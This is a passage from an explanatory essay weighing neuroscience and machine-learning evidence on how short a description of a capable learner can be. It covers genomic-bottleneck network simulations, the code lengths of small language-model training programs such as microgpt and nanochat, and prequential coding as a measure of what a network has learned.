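Neurons in normal visual cortex respond best to lines at particular angles, and neighbouring neurons usually prefer similar angles. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for the same pattern in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. The neurons were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex, but their arrangement was less orderly. Pinwheels, points around which the preferred angles rotate, had a density of 1.1 per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual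 cortex.

Connections within the cortex had changed too. A dye injection at one point labelled an average of 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired auditory cortex and visual cortex, compared with four in normal auditory cortex. The patches in rewired cortex were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex. So input can give auditory cortex much, but not all, of the organization of visual cortex.

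Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a follow-up experiment that tested what the animals perceived. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left when a light reached the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated the signal as light even though it reached auditory cortex. According to Makin and Krakauer, when the researchers later destroyed that cortex, the animals became much worse at detecting the light but could still detect sounds.

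Makin and Krakauer don't think the auditory cortex acquired a new function. They suggest that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. The task required the ferrets to detect a light, not to distinguish lines at different angles, so it didn't show that they used the new map. But the ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though with lower acuity than normal, so the pathway supported more than light detection.

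Even if Makin and Krakauer are right, their explanation supports the idea of a compact design, because a circuit that can process either sight or sound needs to be described only once. But a shared circuit may not be a powerful general learner, and the less orderly map suggests that the areas also differ in innate ways. The ferret experiments are therefore evidence for a mixture of general processing and fixed structure.

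During recovery from brain damage, too, a brain region can appear to learn a new function when it is strengthening connections it already had. Makin and Krakauer describe mice in which an induced stroke destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Neighbouring patches already contained some cells that responded to that whisker. These cells became more responsive when the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on the remaining one, but no other cells began responding to it.

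### What other people supply

A child alone in a forest could learn that stones fall, but not that a particular sound means "stone", because that is a convention among people. Language also lets children learn about distant places and the past, and teaching gives them methods that took many people a long time to find.

A lesson can save far more effort than its length in bits suggests. Suppose a plant is safe to eat only after a procedure with 20 choices between two options, and only one combination works. A person who finds out only at the end whether a combination worked might need to try 2²⁰, or about a million, of them. A teacher can communicate the right one in 20 bits. If each step gave its own feedback, the learner could find the procedure in about 20 trials, so culture saves the most effort when partial success is hard to recognize.

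Culture makes it harder to infer human ability from the size of the genome. An adult who can do calculus learned it with teachers, books and notation, so her ability doesn't show that 25 to 120 megabytes of DNA would be enough for a solitary person to discover it. People with nearly the same genomes as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or algebra.

A defender of the forecasters' argument can answer that human brains produced the culture. In principle, a program could simulate many people in a natural world and wait for them to invent mathematics, so culture need not add much to the description length if running time is unlimited. But that program would have to simulate billions of lives, so culture becomes a valuable input when running time is limited to something practical. AI developers can supply much of it as text, though written records leave out many of the demonstrations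 and corrections a child receives.

The same problem affects comparisons with chimpanzees. A commenter on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* argues that chimpanzees sometimes copy one another's techniques but don't teach them comprehensively. The commenter guesses that humans gained their advantage mainly from understanding other minds and communicating better, and less from improvements in general intelligence. This is speculation, but it fits the small genetic difference between the species, because a modest change that let people pass on more of what they learned could have had effects that grew with every generation.

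If that is right, an individual human brain differs from a chimpanzee brain much less than the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements suggests. But nobody can ethically raise children without language or teaching, so researchers can't separate the contributions of genes and culture in people as cleanly as they can those of wiring and experience in fish.

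## Simulations that pass a network through a small genome

Zebrafish larvae can follow a moving scene without practice, so their genome must encode a circuit that works from the start. The rearing experiments don't show how the genome does this in so little space, but simulations can test whether it's possible. In these, a small neural network called the genomic network generates the connection strengths of a larger one. Researchers then measure how well the larger network performs before it has any training of its own.

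### Networks generated from a formula

An indirect encoding is a description that generates a network without listing its connections. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve programs by mutation and selection, used such encodings long before Zador named the genomic bottleneck. HyperNEAT, an early example from 2009, gives every neuron a position in space and evolves a compact network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026, *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*).

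Suppose neurons lie along a line from 0 to 1. For neurons less than 0.1 apart, the connection strength is

w = 1 − 10|x₁ − x₂|,

and for all others it is zero. This formula connects each neuron to its neighbours, most strongly to the nearest, whether the line holds a hundred neurons or a million. Adding a sine wave to the formula would repeat a pattern along the line. HyperNEAT's developers used this property to apply one evolved formula to denser and denser grids of neurons.

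Hypernetworks, which Ha, Dai and Le described in 2016, brought a similar idea to mainstream machine learning. One network generates the weights of another, and the generator is trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts each of its weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Koulakov and colleagues built on this work, but they wanted to model innate ability, so they judged a genomic network by how well the large network performs a task before training, without requiring it to reproduce a particular set of weights exactly.

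### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

The simplest test uses a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), a middle layer of 800 neurons and ten outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all.

Each neuron has a label of ten binary digits. A pixel's label gives its column and row in five digits each, using a code in which neighbouring positions differ by one digit. For example, 7 is 00100 and 8 is 01100. The neurons in the middle layer are simply numbered. The genomic network takes the 20 digits of two neurons' labels and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on all 627,200 pairs of a pixel and a middle neuron fills in the first layer of connections. A second genomic network fills in the next layer, and a tiny third one sets the thresholds of the middle neurons. Koulakov and colleagues compare the digits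 to molecular tags on a neuron's surface, like the markers that could compress a fly's table of cell types.

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task, here with 10,000 images.
2. Train the genomic networks to reproduce the weights that result, using a sample of them.
3. Generate a complete new set of weights from the genomic networks, and put these in place of the trained ones.
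4. Return to the first step.

The digit experiment ran 500 cycles. A small example shows why one cycle isn't enough. Suppose a network has two weights and performs its task perfectly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 6, but its genome can only produce two equal weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the nearest solution, (1.2, 2.4). The closest the genome can get is (1.8, 1.8), which gives a sum of 5.4. Training from there gives (1.92, 2.04), which the genome turns into (1.98, 1.98), raising the sum to 5.94. Further cycles approach (2, 2), the only solution the genome can produce. Many different sets of weights can perform the same task, and repeating the cycle moves the large network toward a set that compresses well.

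The goal is to minimize

J = E₀(G) + λH(G),

where E₀ is the large network's error before training, H is the amount of information in the genome *G*, and λ sets how much a larger genome counts against it. Koulakov and colleagues use the number of adjustable numbers in the genomic networks as a stand-in for H. In the digit test, going from 613 numbers to 1,973 cuts the error from 21% to 6%. The larger genome is therefore better if λ is below about 0.00011 per number. In practice, they fix the size of the genome and minimize the error for that size.

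### Performance before training

The table gives the main results. Compression is the number of weights in the large network divided by the number in its genomic networks.

| Task | Large network | Compression | Before training | Fully trained, without a genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
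| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider (a video game) | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | Near the trained score | Trained score |
| HalfCheetah (a simulated running animal) | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Near the trained score | Trained score |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on the digits or the photographs, so the genomic networks pass on a good deal of skill. When Koulakov and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit network, its accuracy fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights matters too. The shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary one, presumably because weights of suitable sizes help even in the wrong places.

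The compression ratios are hard to compare across tasks. An untrained network already scores about half as much as a trained one at BeamRider, so there was less skill to compress than the 3,500-fold figure suggests. HalfCheetah's network was already small, and compressing it further lowered its starting performance only modestly, so 4.9-fold isn't a hard limit.

A high ratio can also mean that the original network was larger than it needed to be. Koulakov and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. If that were true of the digit network, about 64,000 weights would be enough. The genomic networks would then be only about 32 times smaller than the pruned network.

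Finding a short description took more training than finding an ordinary solution. The digit experiment took the equivalent of 83 complete passes over the training images, compared with about 20 for an ordinary network to reach 98%. The photograph experiment took 5,000 passes, in 500 cycles of ten. The photograph network also has nine layers, and randomly initialized genomic networks produced versions of it that couldn't learn. Koulakov and colleagues therefore mixed trained weights, which bypassed the genome, with generated ones early on. The trained share in cycle *n* was e^(−n/20), which falls to 37% after 20 cycles and below 1% after 100.

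### How the genome grows with the network

Koulakov and colleagues claim that the minimum size of a genomic network grows only with log *N*, where *N* is the number of neurons in the large network. Giving each neuron a unique binary label takes log₂ *N* digits. Doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label, so the genomic network needs only two more inputs if its inner layers stay the same size.

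By their account, a hypernetwork stores *D* numbers for each neuron, so its size grows in proportion to *N*. Even at one bit per neuron, the 10¹⁰ neurons of the human cortex would need ten billion bits, more than the raw genome can hold. The binary labels avoid this problem because the genome doesn't store them.

But the claim concerns the information needed to tell neurons apart, and a brain needs more than that. Labels for 10¹⁰ neurons have 34 binary digits. A genomic network with the same inner layers as the largest one for digit recognition would then have 2,391 adjustable numbers, or about ten kilobytes at 32 bits each. It would return a connection strength for every pair of neurons in the cortex, but it could produce at most 2^(76,512) different wirings, and there is no reason to expect any of them to work as a cortex. The inner layers would have to grow with the amount of specific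 structure the task requires. Koulakov and colleagues derive the log *N* rule from the size of the labels, so we can't use it to work out how fast that requirement grows.

The simulation also assigns each neuron a unique label without using any space in the simulated genome, whereas an embryo has to put the right molecules on the right cells. Lineage and position may largely determine which cells get which molecules, as they seem to in the fly, but the instructions for this still take up space in a real genome.

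### Compression as regularization

Regularization is any method that makes a network less likely to fit accidental details of its training data, often by keeping its weights simple. Koulakov and colleagues expected a small genome to have this effect and to preserve wiring patterns that would also help with related tasks.

Their first test of this failed. They generated a network from a genome trained on digits, then trained it to recognize images of clothing in the same format. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspect that both tasks are too simple to require general knowledge about images.

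The photographs gave better results. An ordinary network took about 20 passes over a set of house-number images to learn them, while one that started with weights trained on the photographs needed a single pass. A network generated from the photograph genome did just as well, although the genome contained 92 times fewer numbers. When Koulakov and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the trained layer. But transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, as with the clothing. The early layers of such networks tend to detect features that many images share, while the last ones are specific to the categories in the training set, so compression can make the shared features easier to reuse without making the specific ones useful for other categories.

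HalfCheetah, a simulated animal rewarded mainly for forward speed, is a more striking example. Without a genomic bottleneck, it usually learns an odd gait, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. After 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally. Koulakov and colleagues then raised gravity by 50%. The compressed network did poorly at first but improved within several hundred attempts, whereas the uncompressed one learned much more slowly because its odd gaits didn't work in stronger gravity. This is good evidence that the procedure favoured more robust solutions, but it comes from only a few training runs, and repeatedly regenerating the network may have contributed as well as the small genome.

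Compression also didn't make the photograph network learn faster on its own task. The genome let it start at 76%, but from there it improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had just reached 76%.

### From the simulations to brains

The algorithm is Lamarckian, since what one generation learns directly changes the genome of the next. Koulakov and colleagues reply that ordinary evolution produces a similar result through the Baldwin effect. If animals that learn a behaviour quickly survive more often, selection favours genes that bring them closer to the behaviour at birth. After many generations, the behaviour may be innate even though what the animals learned never changed their DNA.

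This reply is reasonable about the outcome, but gradient descent is a far easier search than natural selection. It calculates which way to change every number in the genome, whereas natural selection only filters genomes by which animals survive. The simulations show that short genomes exist for several small tasks, and that result holds however the genomes were found. But the simulations are much weaker evidence that evolution could find a short genome for a large brain.

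The scale of compression is also very different. By the earlier estimates, a list of the human cortex's connections is about four million times as large as the functional genome. In the simulations, the highest compression that kept a network's starting performance close to the trained level was about 3,500-fold, for an old video game. Larger networks may well compress further, but the experiments changed the task along with network size, so they don't show a clear trend.

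The most serious limitation for the forecasters' argument is that the genomic network encodes a skill rather than a learning rule. The large network can recognize digits or play BeamRider as soon as the genome generates it, just as a spider can build a web without being taught. The large network learns by ordinary gradient descent, which the experimenters supply and don't count as part of the genome. The compression figures therefore don't show how short the description of a general learner can be. They fit Zador's picture of compressed innate wiring more directly. They also support the more modest idea, which both sides accept, that a short description can generate a large network that does something useful.

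### Random connections between cell types

In the original algorithm, a given genome always produces the same network. Real development is noisier, as the genetically identical worms and the two halves of the fly brain show. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues replaced the genomic network with a table of cell types. For each pair of types, the table gives the mean and spread of the connection strengths, and development draws each strength at random from that distribution.

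Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million possible connections between them. With 50 types in each layer, there are 2,500 pairs of types. The table holds two numbers for each pair, or 5,000 in total, which is a 200-fold compression. With as many types as neurons, there is no compression, and with only one type, the method gives something close to the random weights an ordinary network starts with.

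On both digits and photographs, the original algorithm did better at low compression and the random one did better at high compression. The random method could in principle always do at least as well as the original by setting every spread to zero, but its training procedure penalizes very small spreads, so some noise always remains. This noise hurts performance when the genome is large enough to be precise. Lachi and colleagues suggest that randomness may be especially useful to animals with large brains, whose genomes have to compress the most.

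Results on movement tasks were less impressive. Even without compression, a simulated four-legged "ant" earned only about 75% of the reward earned by an ordinary trained network, and HalfCheetah earned about 45%. Performance declined slowly as the number of types fell, then quickly once there were about 16.

Because the wiring is random, one genome produces a population of different networks. Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks for the ant and tested each with normal and longer legs. Networks that did well with one body tended to do well with the other (a correlation of 0.64). For a simulated four-legged robot, performance on rough ground had almost no correlation with performance on stairs (0.065), so some individuals were suited to one and some to the other. This result is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the robot's genome was trained on every terrain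 or only on stairs. Still, such variation could help a species in an unpredictable environment, since at least some individuals would probably cope.

The average randomly wired ant also did better than a network in which every connection had exactly its mean strength. Lachi and colleagues explain this mathematically by the shape of the error around the mean. A simpler reason may be that the mean network contains duplicate neurons. All its neurons of one type receive identical inputs and therefore do the same thing, so a layer of 128 neurons with 64 types has only 64 distinct neurons. Random differences make the duplicates useful. Training also rewarded only randomly drawn networks, so it isn't surprising that the mean one did worse.

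Lachi and colleagues don't claim that their model accurately represents evolution or development. But it is a working example of a network that has a short description even though chance determines most of its individual connections.

### Copies of one module

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of a single module and used a genomic network to generate the links between the copies. The work draws on reservoir computing, in which a network's internal connections stay fixed and training changes only how the output is computed from the network's activity.

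One of their tasks was parity. The network receives ones and zeros one at a time and reports whether the last *n* digits contained an odd number of ones. After 1, 0, 1, for example, the correct answer for *n* = 3 is "even". The researchers first trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons for *n* = 2. Once it passed 98% accuracy, they added a copy to handle *n* = 3, then another for *n* = 4, and so on up to *n* = 40. The copies had identical internal connections, but earlier work had found that the links between modules couldn't simply be copied too.

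Linking 39 modules of 80 neurons takes 38 × 80², or about 243,000 weights. The genomic network had three layers of 16 neurons. It took the indices of the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module as input, and returned the weight of the link. Its size stayed nearly constant as the number of modules grew. But it increased with the size of a module, apparently because the network learns ten numbers for each index, so this design doesn't achieve the log *N* scaling that Koulakov and colleagues describe.

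The generated links were also much more regular than those that Hamidi and colleagues trained directly. From one module to the next, the strengths of corresponding links had an average correlation of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for direct training. A handful of basic patterns could reproduce most of the generated links across 30 modules, whereas reproducing the directly trained links took more than 20. Both versions solved equally hard problems, so much of the irregularity in the directly trained network was evidently unnecessary.

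This supports the idea of compression as regularization, but the tasks suit compression unusually well. Parity repeats the same operation at every step, so a solution with nearly identical links should exist. The generated networks also kept more accuracy when the researchers added noise to the links, at least with fewer than 60 neurons per module. But the noise had the same absolute size in both versions while the weights differed in size, so the noise may have been smaller relative to the weights in one version. Some of the genomic networks also took much longer than others to begin learning, depending on their random starting values.

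### One rule for every age

An animal has to survive while its brain is growing, but the simulations described so far leave this out. Fehrman and colleagues added age to HyperNEAT's formula. Their generator takes the coordinates of two neurons and a number *T* from 0 (the youngest brain) to 1 (the mature one). It returns the strength of the connection between them and a second value that determines whether the connection exists.

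They tested it with two simulated brains. One is loosely based on a fish and grows from 80 to 164 neurons between the senses and the motor outputs. The other is an abstract ring that grows from 20 to 296. Each had to perform either the optomotor response, which zebrafish larvae develop even in darkness, or swimming toward a light. Mutation and selection found the formulas over 200 generations, without gradients or Lamarckian inheritance, so these simulations are better evidence about what evolution can find than the digit experiments.

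Formulas that evolved only in the youngest brain or only in the mature brain generally failed at other ages. Those that evolved at three ages (the youngest, the middle and the oldest) usually worked at the ages in between as well. The wiring changed considerably with age. Some networks came to depend on neurons born later, while others did almost as well without them. Behaviour can therefore stay stable over a lifetime without a fixed list of connections or a separate description for each age.

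But the formula describes only part of the growing brain. Fehrman and colleagues decided in advance when each neuron would appear, where it would sit, which regions could connect and how quickly neurons would respond. A real genome has to specify all of that too, or at least the processes that produce it.

### Learning in grown networks

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) used a genome that does control growth. Its 54 numbers govern three chemicals that spread across a grid and suppress one another, much as in Turing's theory of embryology. Growth starts from a single cell. The local concentrations determine whether a cell divides, becomes a neuron or does nothing, and neurons then extend fibres by following the chemicals. The genome doesn't specify any particular neuron or connection.

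Researchers grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested each on balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. About 95% did badly, averaging fewer than 200 steps, but 769 were nearly perfect. For comparison, the researchers made random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the competent ones. Only 0.56% of these were competent, compared with 4.7% of the grown networks. Growth therefore seems to favour useful wiring, although the two groups also differed in how they got their connection strengths.

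They then added plasticity, meaning that connections change with activity while the network is in use. After each step, a connection of strength *w* between neurons with activities *x* and *y* changes by

Δw = ηxy − dw,

where η is the learning rate and *d* makes strengths decay toward zero. If η is positive, neurons that are active together become more strongly connected, as in the rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. If η is negative, their connection weakens. Two numbers are enough to specify this learning rule for the whole network.

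A very short learning rule can be useful, but how useful depends heavily on the network's wiring. Networks that had averaged between 350 and 450 steps gained an average of about 61 more when Medvid and colleagues chose the best values for each one. Networks that did badly gained only about two, so plasticity couldn't make up for poor wiring. The best values varied so much that using one setting for all the networks lost between 52% and 100% of the possible gain, depending on how good the networks were to begin with. Negative rates worked better in most of the competent networks, probably because they prevent connections from growing out of control.

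Some of the improvement was real adaptation. In one test, gravity doubled partway through, and in another the pole became ten times heavier. When plasticity started only at the moment of change, networks still got about two-thirds of the benefit of having it throughout.

Medvid and colleagues also let the two learning numbers evolve alongside the other 54, but plasticity never improved the final result. On the pole task, evolution without plasticity found perfect networks within one or two generations, so plasticity could not improve the result. On a harder task, swinging up a two-part arm, networks with and without plasticity reached the same level. When part of the arm became heavier during the task, networks that evolved with plasticity did slightly worse (possibly by chance) and took a median of ten generations to reach a level the others reached in three. Evolution had found fixed wiring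 that could handle either weight.

This fits Zador's view that innate wiring accounts for most of the performance on predictable tasks. It doesn't carry over to abilities like language, because no fixed wiring could encode in advance the words a particular child will hear. Testing such abilities would require a task in which every individual faces something its ancestors couldn't have prepared for.

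There is little evidence so far on whether a bottleneck helps find good learning rules. Medvid and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Palm, Najarro and Risi that applied a bottleneck to the rules by which connections change, rather than to the connections themselves. The simple version of the method performed poorly, which suggests that learning rules and the compressed code for them are hard to optimize together.

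## Code length in machine learning

In those simulations the experimenters supplied gradient descent, so no genome had to encode it. But gradient descent also has a code length, as does the rest of a modern learning system. Programmers have published complete systems, so anyone can count the lines of code.

Training produces a file of weights using the training code, the libraries and hardware that run the code, and the training data. The code corresponds to a person's innate specification, the libraries and hardware to the machinery of the egg cell, the data to experience, and the weights to the adult's synapses. The forecasters' argument is about the code.

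### A language model in 200 lines

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a 200-line program in plain Python, with no added libraries. It trains a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and then generates text with it. Karpathy describes the program as the full algorithm and writes that "everything else is just efficiency".

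*Karpathy's MicroGPT* divides the program into six parts. The program loads 32,000 names and splits them into tokens, the units the network predicts, which here are the 26 letters and a marker for the boundary between names. It then defines the network and calculates how each weight affects the error. The training loop adjusts the weights, and a final loop generates new names.

Karpathy's earlier program llm.c is a more practical example. According to Willison (2024), its 4,000 lines can train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in 90 minutes on a server with eight specialized chips. The table's figures are for the smallest version of GPT-2 and are based on assumed values of 40 characters per line of code, four bytes per token of text and 32 bits per weight.

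| | microgpt | GPT-2, trained with llm.c |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 8 kilobytes | 160 kilobytes |
| Libraries and hardware | Python, any computer | C compiler, Nvidia's software, eight A100 chips |
| Training data | 32,000 names, 0.2 megabytes | 10 billion tokens, 40 gigabytes |
| Trained weights | 4,192 numbers, 17 kilobytes | 124 million numbers, 500 megabytes |

Most of the additional code and hardware is there for speed. Training a network with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, a rule of thumb also used in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). For the smallest GPT-2 and 10 billion tokens, that is about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. If plain Python runs ten million per second, a 200-line program would need more than 23,000 years. A time limit therefore increases the description length. The shortest program for training GPT-2 may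 be a few kilobytes long, but one that finishes in an afternoon has to be longer.

Deciding how much of the libraries to count is harder. A popular library such as PyTorch is far larger than the programs that use it, but most of its functions are irrelevant to any given model. microgpt shows that the operations a language model needs fit into 200 lines if speed doesn't matter. It still needs Python and a chip, but like the parts of an egg that yeast also has, these serve many other purposes and contain no knowledge of language.

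### What a chatbot adds

Turning a model that predicts text into one that answers questions takes further steps. nanochat, another of Karpathy's programs, covers the whole process, from splitting text into tokens to a web page for chatting. Willison (2025) describes it as about 8,000 lines, mostly Python that uses PyTorch. Four hours of training on rented chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. After 12 hours, the model slightly outperforms GPT-2.

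nanochat's code is 334 kilobytes of text. Ordinary compression software would probably reduce it to about 100 kilobytes, or 0.4% of even the lowest estimate of the functional genome. But the cheap model isn't very capable. After a run of just under four hours, it solved 7.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, it scored 31.5%.

Better models need few changes to this kind of code. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that GPT-3 hardly differed from GPT-2 in design. The only change Karpathy mentions is a doubling of the amount of text the model could process at once, from 1,024 tokens to 2,048, which takes a few bits to specify. But GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 30 times as many as in the llm.c run. *microgpt demystifying llms* lists the differences between microgpt and ChatGPT, including a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, calculations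 on many numbers at once and hundreds of billions of weights, but none of them changes the basic training loop.

The leading laboratories keep their training code private, so outsiders can't measure its length. A million lines would take about 40 megabytes, which is within the range for the functional genome. Much of the code would presumably clean data, recover from hardware failures and serve users, and much of the genome similarly keeps cells alive.

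The larger omission is probably in the later stages of training, where the model learns from examples of good answers and automatically graded tasks, all of which people have to write or select. A hundred thousand examples of two kilobytes each would take 200 megabytes, more than the functional genome. This material counts as data, but it serves some of the same functions as an animal's innate rewards and drives, which were the largest part of the brain's innate specification in the rough estimates above. A count of code alone therefore leaves out much of what makes a chatbot useful.

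### Measuring what a network has learned

The size of a weight file is a poor measure of what a network has learned, because the file is just as large before training, when the weights are random numbers. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used a better measure, prequential coding, which encodes the data one item at a time using what the network has learned from the earlier items.

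Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. They also have the same training program, including the starting weights. Their untrained network assigns a probability to each possible first label, and Alice uses a code that gives likely labels short messages. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a label with probability 1/8 takes three. Once Bob has the label, both of them train their networks on it and use the improved networks for the next one. The total is

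L = Σ log₂ [1 / pᵢ(yᵢ)],

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to label *i* after training on the earlier ones. Alice never sends any weights, but at the end Bob has the same trained network as she does. (In practice, Blier and Ollivier retrained the network only at certain points and encoded the labels in blocks.)

The network's share of this message can be estimated as the message's length minus the number of bits the same labels would take if Bob had the final network from the start. On a graph of the error during training, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same picture.

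microgpt can serve as an example. It starts out needing about 4.75 bits per character, the same as guessing among 27 equally likely tokens, and ends at about 3.42. Suppose it reads a thousand names of seven characters each, and its error falls in a straight line over the first 500 names and then stays level. The area is a triangle 3,500 characters wide and 1.33 bits high, or about 2,300 bits. On these assumptions, the model learned about 290 bytes' worth of information about names, although its weights take 17 kilobytes to store.

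Blier and Ollivier found a much larger gap for images of handwritten digits. Sending 60,000 labels without a network takes 199,000 bits, or log₂ 10 for each. Prequential coding took 4,100 bits, and the trained network recognized 99.5% of new digits. Sending the weights of another, slightly less accurate network as 32-bit numbers would take over 8.6 million bits, more than 40 times as many as sending the labels without a network. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, prequential coding reduced the labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300.

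The same network can also memorize random labels. Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no set of random labels has a code noticeably shorter than the plain list. A network that reproduces 60,000 random labels must therefore contain about 199,000 bits about them, whereas one that learned to recognize digits needs at most a few thousand, even though both can have the same number of weights.

These figures leave out the training code and the images, which Bob already has. They include the extra bits needed to encode labels that the network predicted badly early on. On the photographs, the best network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 before the total message became shorter than a plain list of labels. Large networks can overfit when they have seen only a few examples, and the resulting bad predictions make the message longer.

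### Separating the model from its data

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes prequential coding as a single program that outputs both the data and the trained model, which makes the total length valid. Estimating the model's length by subtracting the length of the data given the model is less reliable because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, both numbers are only upper bounds. Suppose the data and the model together take 100 bits, and the data take 60 once the model is known, which leaves 40 for the model. If the measured values are 105 and 90, the subtraction gives only 15.

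*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of the estimate is sound under certain conditions. If the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is at least as large as the network's description length, on average over the possible sets of labels. In the paper's experiments on photographs, the difference also correlated above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on the training images. The proof doesn't guarantee the figure for any one network, so the 290 bytes for microgpt would be only an estimate even if the curve were exact.

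*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also builds on prequential coding. Yang and colleagues explain that its measure subtracts the error on separate test data instead, so it can't be calculated from the training run alone.

A different method avoids the subtraction. Prequential coding has to record the exact training data, including accidental details that don't affect what the model learns. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, instead have a "student" model train on text that it generates itself, with a "teacher" model choosing among the samples. The teacher learns from real text. At each step:

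1. The student generates a numbered series of samples, using a random-number generator that the receiver also has.
2. The teacher picks one, following a rule that makes its choices as varied as text from the teacher itself.
3. The message records the number of the chosen sample, and the student trains on it.

The receiver can repeat the student's training from these numbers without having the teacher or the real text. If the teacher assigns probability *Q*(x) to a text *x* and the student assigns *P*(x), each choice takes roughly

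Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

bits. Suppose only two texts are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the student gives each 1/2. Recording a particular text with the student's code would take one bit, but this method takes about 0.19, apart from a small overhead that becomes negligible when each sample is a large batch. If the two models agree completely, the first sample will do and the choice takes almost nothing.

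Qiu and colleagues encode language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data in about one bit per weight, while the best methods that compress the weights directly need about four. At one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights would take 125 megabytes, instead of two gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. They also found that among models that predict text equally well, the larger ones had shorter codes.

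This weakens any argument that infers the amount of information in a brain from its number of synapses. But 125 megabytes is slightly more than the highest estimate of the functional genome in the range above, and it describes a trained model, so the relevant comparison is with an educated adult, who has also taken in a lifetime of experience.

### Large networks from short programs

If someone has the training code and the data, a complete description of the trained weights can be extremely short: "run this program on this data". So, for weights *w*,

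K(w) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c,

where the seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. For a language model, the data term could be enormous. In some other systems, it nearly disappears.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games. Its training data came from the rules of chess and its own moves. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the trained network takes megabytes to store. By the inequality, the network's true description length is tiny. Turning the short description into the network took thousands of hours on Google's AI chips, so under a practical time limit the weights contain a great deal of information that the short description doesn't.

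Finzi and colleagues show with cellular automata that equally short rules can generate data with very different amounts for a model to learn. In these simulations, each cell in a row is on or off, and a rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so it takes eight bits to specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn with rule 15, made no progress with rule 30, and kept improving with rule 54 as training continued.

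AlphaZero is the best evidence from machine learning that a short program can produce expert ability without human knowledge in its training data. But the rules of chess describe the game completely and a computer can play millions of games quickly, while a child has no comparable simulator of the world.

### Learning rules found by search

People designed the learning rules in all of these systems, but a computer can also search for one. Learning didn't help in the simulated tasks of Medvid and colleagues because evolution could find fixed wiring that solved them. Wang, Tian and colleagues prevented this in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) by placing each simulated animal in a new random maze. The animal had eight attempts to find the goal, so it had to remember what it learned on the earlier ones.

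The connections start with random strengths. During the animal's life, a connection between neurons with activities *x* and *y* changes by

Δw = m(Axy + Bx + Cy + D),

where *m* is a signal from a single extra neuron that controls how much the network learns at that moment. If every connection had its own A, B, C and D, the rule would need more than 20,000 numbers, four times as many as there are connections. Wang and colleagues instead gave each neuron its own numbers and multiplied those of the two neurons to get the values for the connection between them. The whole simulated genome then has 1,347 numbers, or about five kilobytes at 32 bits each, and controls 5,120 values that change during life.

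The search took a lot of computation to find a short genome. It ran on 360 processors and tested 360 genomes on 12 mazes in each generation, for at least 15,000 generations. That is about 65 million simulated lives, or roughly 48,000 for every number in the genome.

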